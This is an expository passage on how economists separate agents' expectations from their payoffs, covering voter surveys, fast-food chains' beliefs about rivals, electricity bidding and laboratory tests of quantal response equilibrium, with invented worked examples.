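In the first row, people think behaviour is more evenly split than it is, as participants in laboratory experiments often do, and the estimate is about a fifth too low. In the second row, people exaggerate each town's reputation, and the estimate is twice the true value. In both cases, a researcher would conclude that each town is in equilibrium and predict that publishing the true counts would change nothing. But publishing them would widen the difference between the first pair of towns and eliminate it between the second pair.

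When two towns have the same payoffs but behave differently, the estimate of λJ also exceeds 1, no matter how weak conformity really is. Under the consistency condition, such towns must be in different equilibria, which requires λJ to be above 1.

### Asking voters what they expect

Researchers can avoid the assumption by measuring mᵉ directly. Manski (2004) argues that researchers can use people's reported probabilities to relax or check assumptions about expectations, and notes that economists have increasingly collected such reports since the early 1990s.

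*Binary choice under social interactions* (Li and Lee, 2009) compares models in which everyone in a group has the same correct expectation with models that use the expectations people reported. The data come from a survey on voting and its social context, conducted during the 1996 US presidential election. When expectations come from the survey, payoffs are the only unknown, and differences between respondents' expectations show how strongly people respond to one another. The models with reported expectations fit the votes better in every version Li and Lee tried. They also found that the reported expectations were not rational in Brock and Durlauf's sense, because they depended on the characteristics of individual group members.

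That finding contradicts the assumption that the whole group shares a single expectation, but it doesn't show that voters were wrong about the people they knew. Someone who talks politics with a retired farmer and a student should expect different votes from them. *Binary choice models with social network under heterogeneous rational expectations* (Lee, Li and Lin) keeps the assumption that expectations are correct but lets people take each peer's characteristics into account. *Social interactions under incomplete information with heterogeneous expectations* (Yang and Lee, 2017) finds that ignoring such differences biases the estimates.

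People's preferences may influence the expectations they report. According to *Candidate preferences and expectations of election outcomes* (2012), which uses survey data on the 2008 presidential election and statewide elections in 2010, people tended to think their preferred candidate was more likely to win. Committed supporters of opposing candidates regularly differed by 20–30% in their estimates of each candidate's chances. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect. If voters in 1996 also assumed their acquaintances agreed with them, their reported expectations would predict their votes even if nobody cared how anyone else voted. Including these reports in the model could then improve its fit and make conformity look stronger than it was.

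### Working out firms' expectations from their choices

Without a survey, the researcher must infer both expectations and payoffs from the same choices. Aguirregabiria and Jeon (2018), in *Firms' Beliefs and Learning*, point out that this is harder when firms' beliefs need not be correct. A chain may stay out of a town if it would lose little from competition but is sure that a rival will enter, or if it would lose a lot but thinks a rival fairly unlikely.

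Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, found a way to separate firms' beliefs from their payoffs, and applied it to McDonald's and Burger King in the early years of fast food in the United Kingdom. Aguirregabiria (2019), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, reports that McDonald's considered the number of Burger King restaurants in a market when deciding whether to open a new restaurant there, but the number of McDonald's restaurants had almost no effect on Burger King's decisions. Standard equilibrium models of firms that sell similar products can't explain this difference.

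In the 2012 working paper, Aguirregabiria and Magesan state the two assumptions they need. The first, an exclusion restriction, is that the rival's restaurant locations last year have no direct effect on a chain's profit this year, though they affect the rival's costs of expanding and therefore what the chain should expect the rival to do. The second is that a chain's beliefs are correct in markets close to the rival's existing restaurants and unrestricted in more distant markets.

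In a simplified, invented example that ignores future profits, a chain's log odds of opening in a town are α − βB, where B is the probability it assigns to its rival opening there and β measures how much competition hurts.

| Rival's existing restaurants | Rival opens | Chain opens | Chain's log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Near** | 80% | 33% | −0.70 |
| **Middling distance** | 50% | 44% | −0.25 |
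| **Far** | 20% | 48% | −0.10 |

If the chain's expectations were always correct, each 30-point fall in the rival's probability would raise the chain's log odds by the same amount. The first fall raises them by 0.45 and the second by 0.15, so the expectations can't all be correct. This test doesn't require knowing α or β.

If the chain's expectations are correct for near and middling towns, then β = 0.45/0.3 = 1.5 and α = 0.5. Log odds of −0.10 in distant towns then imply that the chain expects its rival to open there with probability B = 0.4, twice the actual probability. A researcher who assumed correct expectations everywhere and fitted a straight line to the three points would estimate β as 1.0 and understate the effect of competition by a third.

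The test can show that some expectations are wrong, but which ones it identifies depends on where the researcher assumes that beliefs are correct. If the chain is instead right about near and distant towns, the same choices imply β = 1.0 and an expectation of 35% at middling distances, where the true figure is 50%.

Aguirregabiria and Magesan found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of the field, reports that assuming correct beliefs in these data leads to substantial underestimates of the effects of competition, as in the example.

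*Inference in Games Without Nash Equilibrium* studies the opening hours of McDonald's and KFC restaurants in China and rejects the hypothesis that KFC's beliefs were unbiased. One of its methods needs no exclusion restriction but works only if one player has more options than the other. If a chain has three options and its rival has two, a single probability B describes what the chain expects its rival to do, while the chain's own choices give two log odds. Both change linearly with B, so the researcher can eliminate B and learn something about payoffs without knowing what the chain expected.

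### Firms with known costs, and firms that learn

Data on costs can replace such assumptions. Aguirregabiria describes a study of the Texas electricity market by Hortaçsu and Puller, who knew the firms' marginal costs and could calculate the bids each should have made. Large firms responded well to their competitors, but small firms missed profitable sales by offering too little power. These mistakes caused more waste than the large firms' market power did. Hortaçsu and Puller interviewed traders and attributed the mistakes to less capable bidding departments. Those departments could have had wrong expectations or responded poorly to correct ones, and the bids alone don't show which.

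Some evidence also suggests that behaviour settles down with experience. After the United Kingdom deregulated its electricity market, firms' bids varied widely and changed often during the first year. The range narrowed greatly during the next year, and after three years the bids were very stable, although demand and costs had hardly changed throughout. Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, whose study Aguirregabiria also summarises, attribute the change to firms learning about their competitors. One would expect stable bids if firms' expectations had become correct, but stable bids don't prove that they had.

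### Wrong expectations or the wrong noise

Whenever expectations are inferred from choices, an error elsewhere in the model can look like a wrong expectation. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in the Bank of Canada working paper *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, measured how serious this can be, using a series of laboratory matching pennies games in which they varied the prizes. They estimated from the choices how participants value money and how the noise is distributed, instead of assuming that value is proportional to the amount and that the noise is logit. Their main assumption was that neither changed from game to game.

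In simulations where players were in a quantal response equilibrium, tests that made the usual assumptions could reject the true model more than 90% of the time, though they were designed to do so only 5% of the time. Among real participants, tests rejected the model for about 70% under the usual assumptions and about 30% under the flexible version.

Very small and very large errors were more common than the logit rule implies, and moderate ones were less common, so the estimated noise was clearly not logit. Participants also tended to choose whichever option was at the top of the screen, whereas the usual models assume that errors don't systematically favour either option.

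The test can't show why the remaining 30% failed it. They may have had wrong expectations, cared about their opponent's payoff, or not been maximising expected utility.
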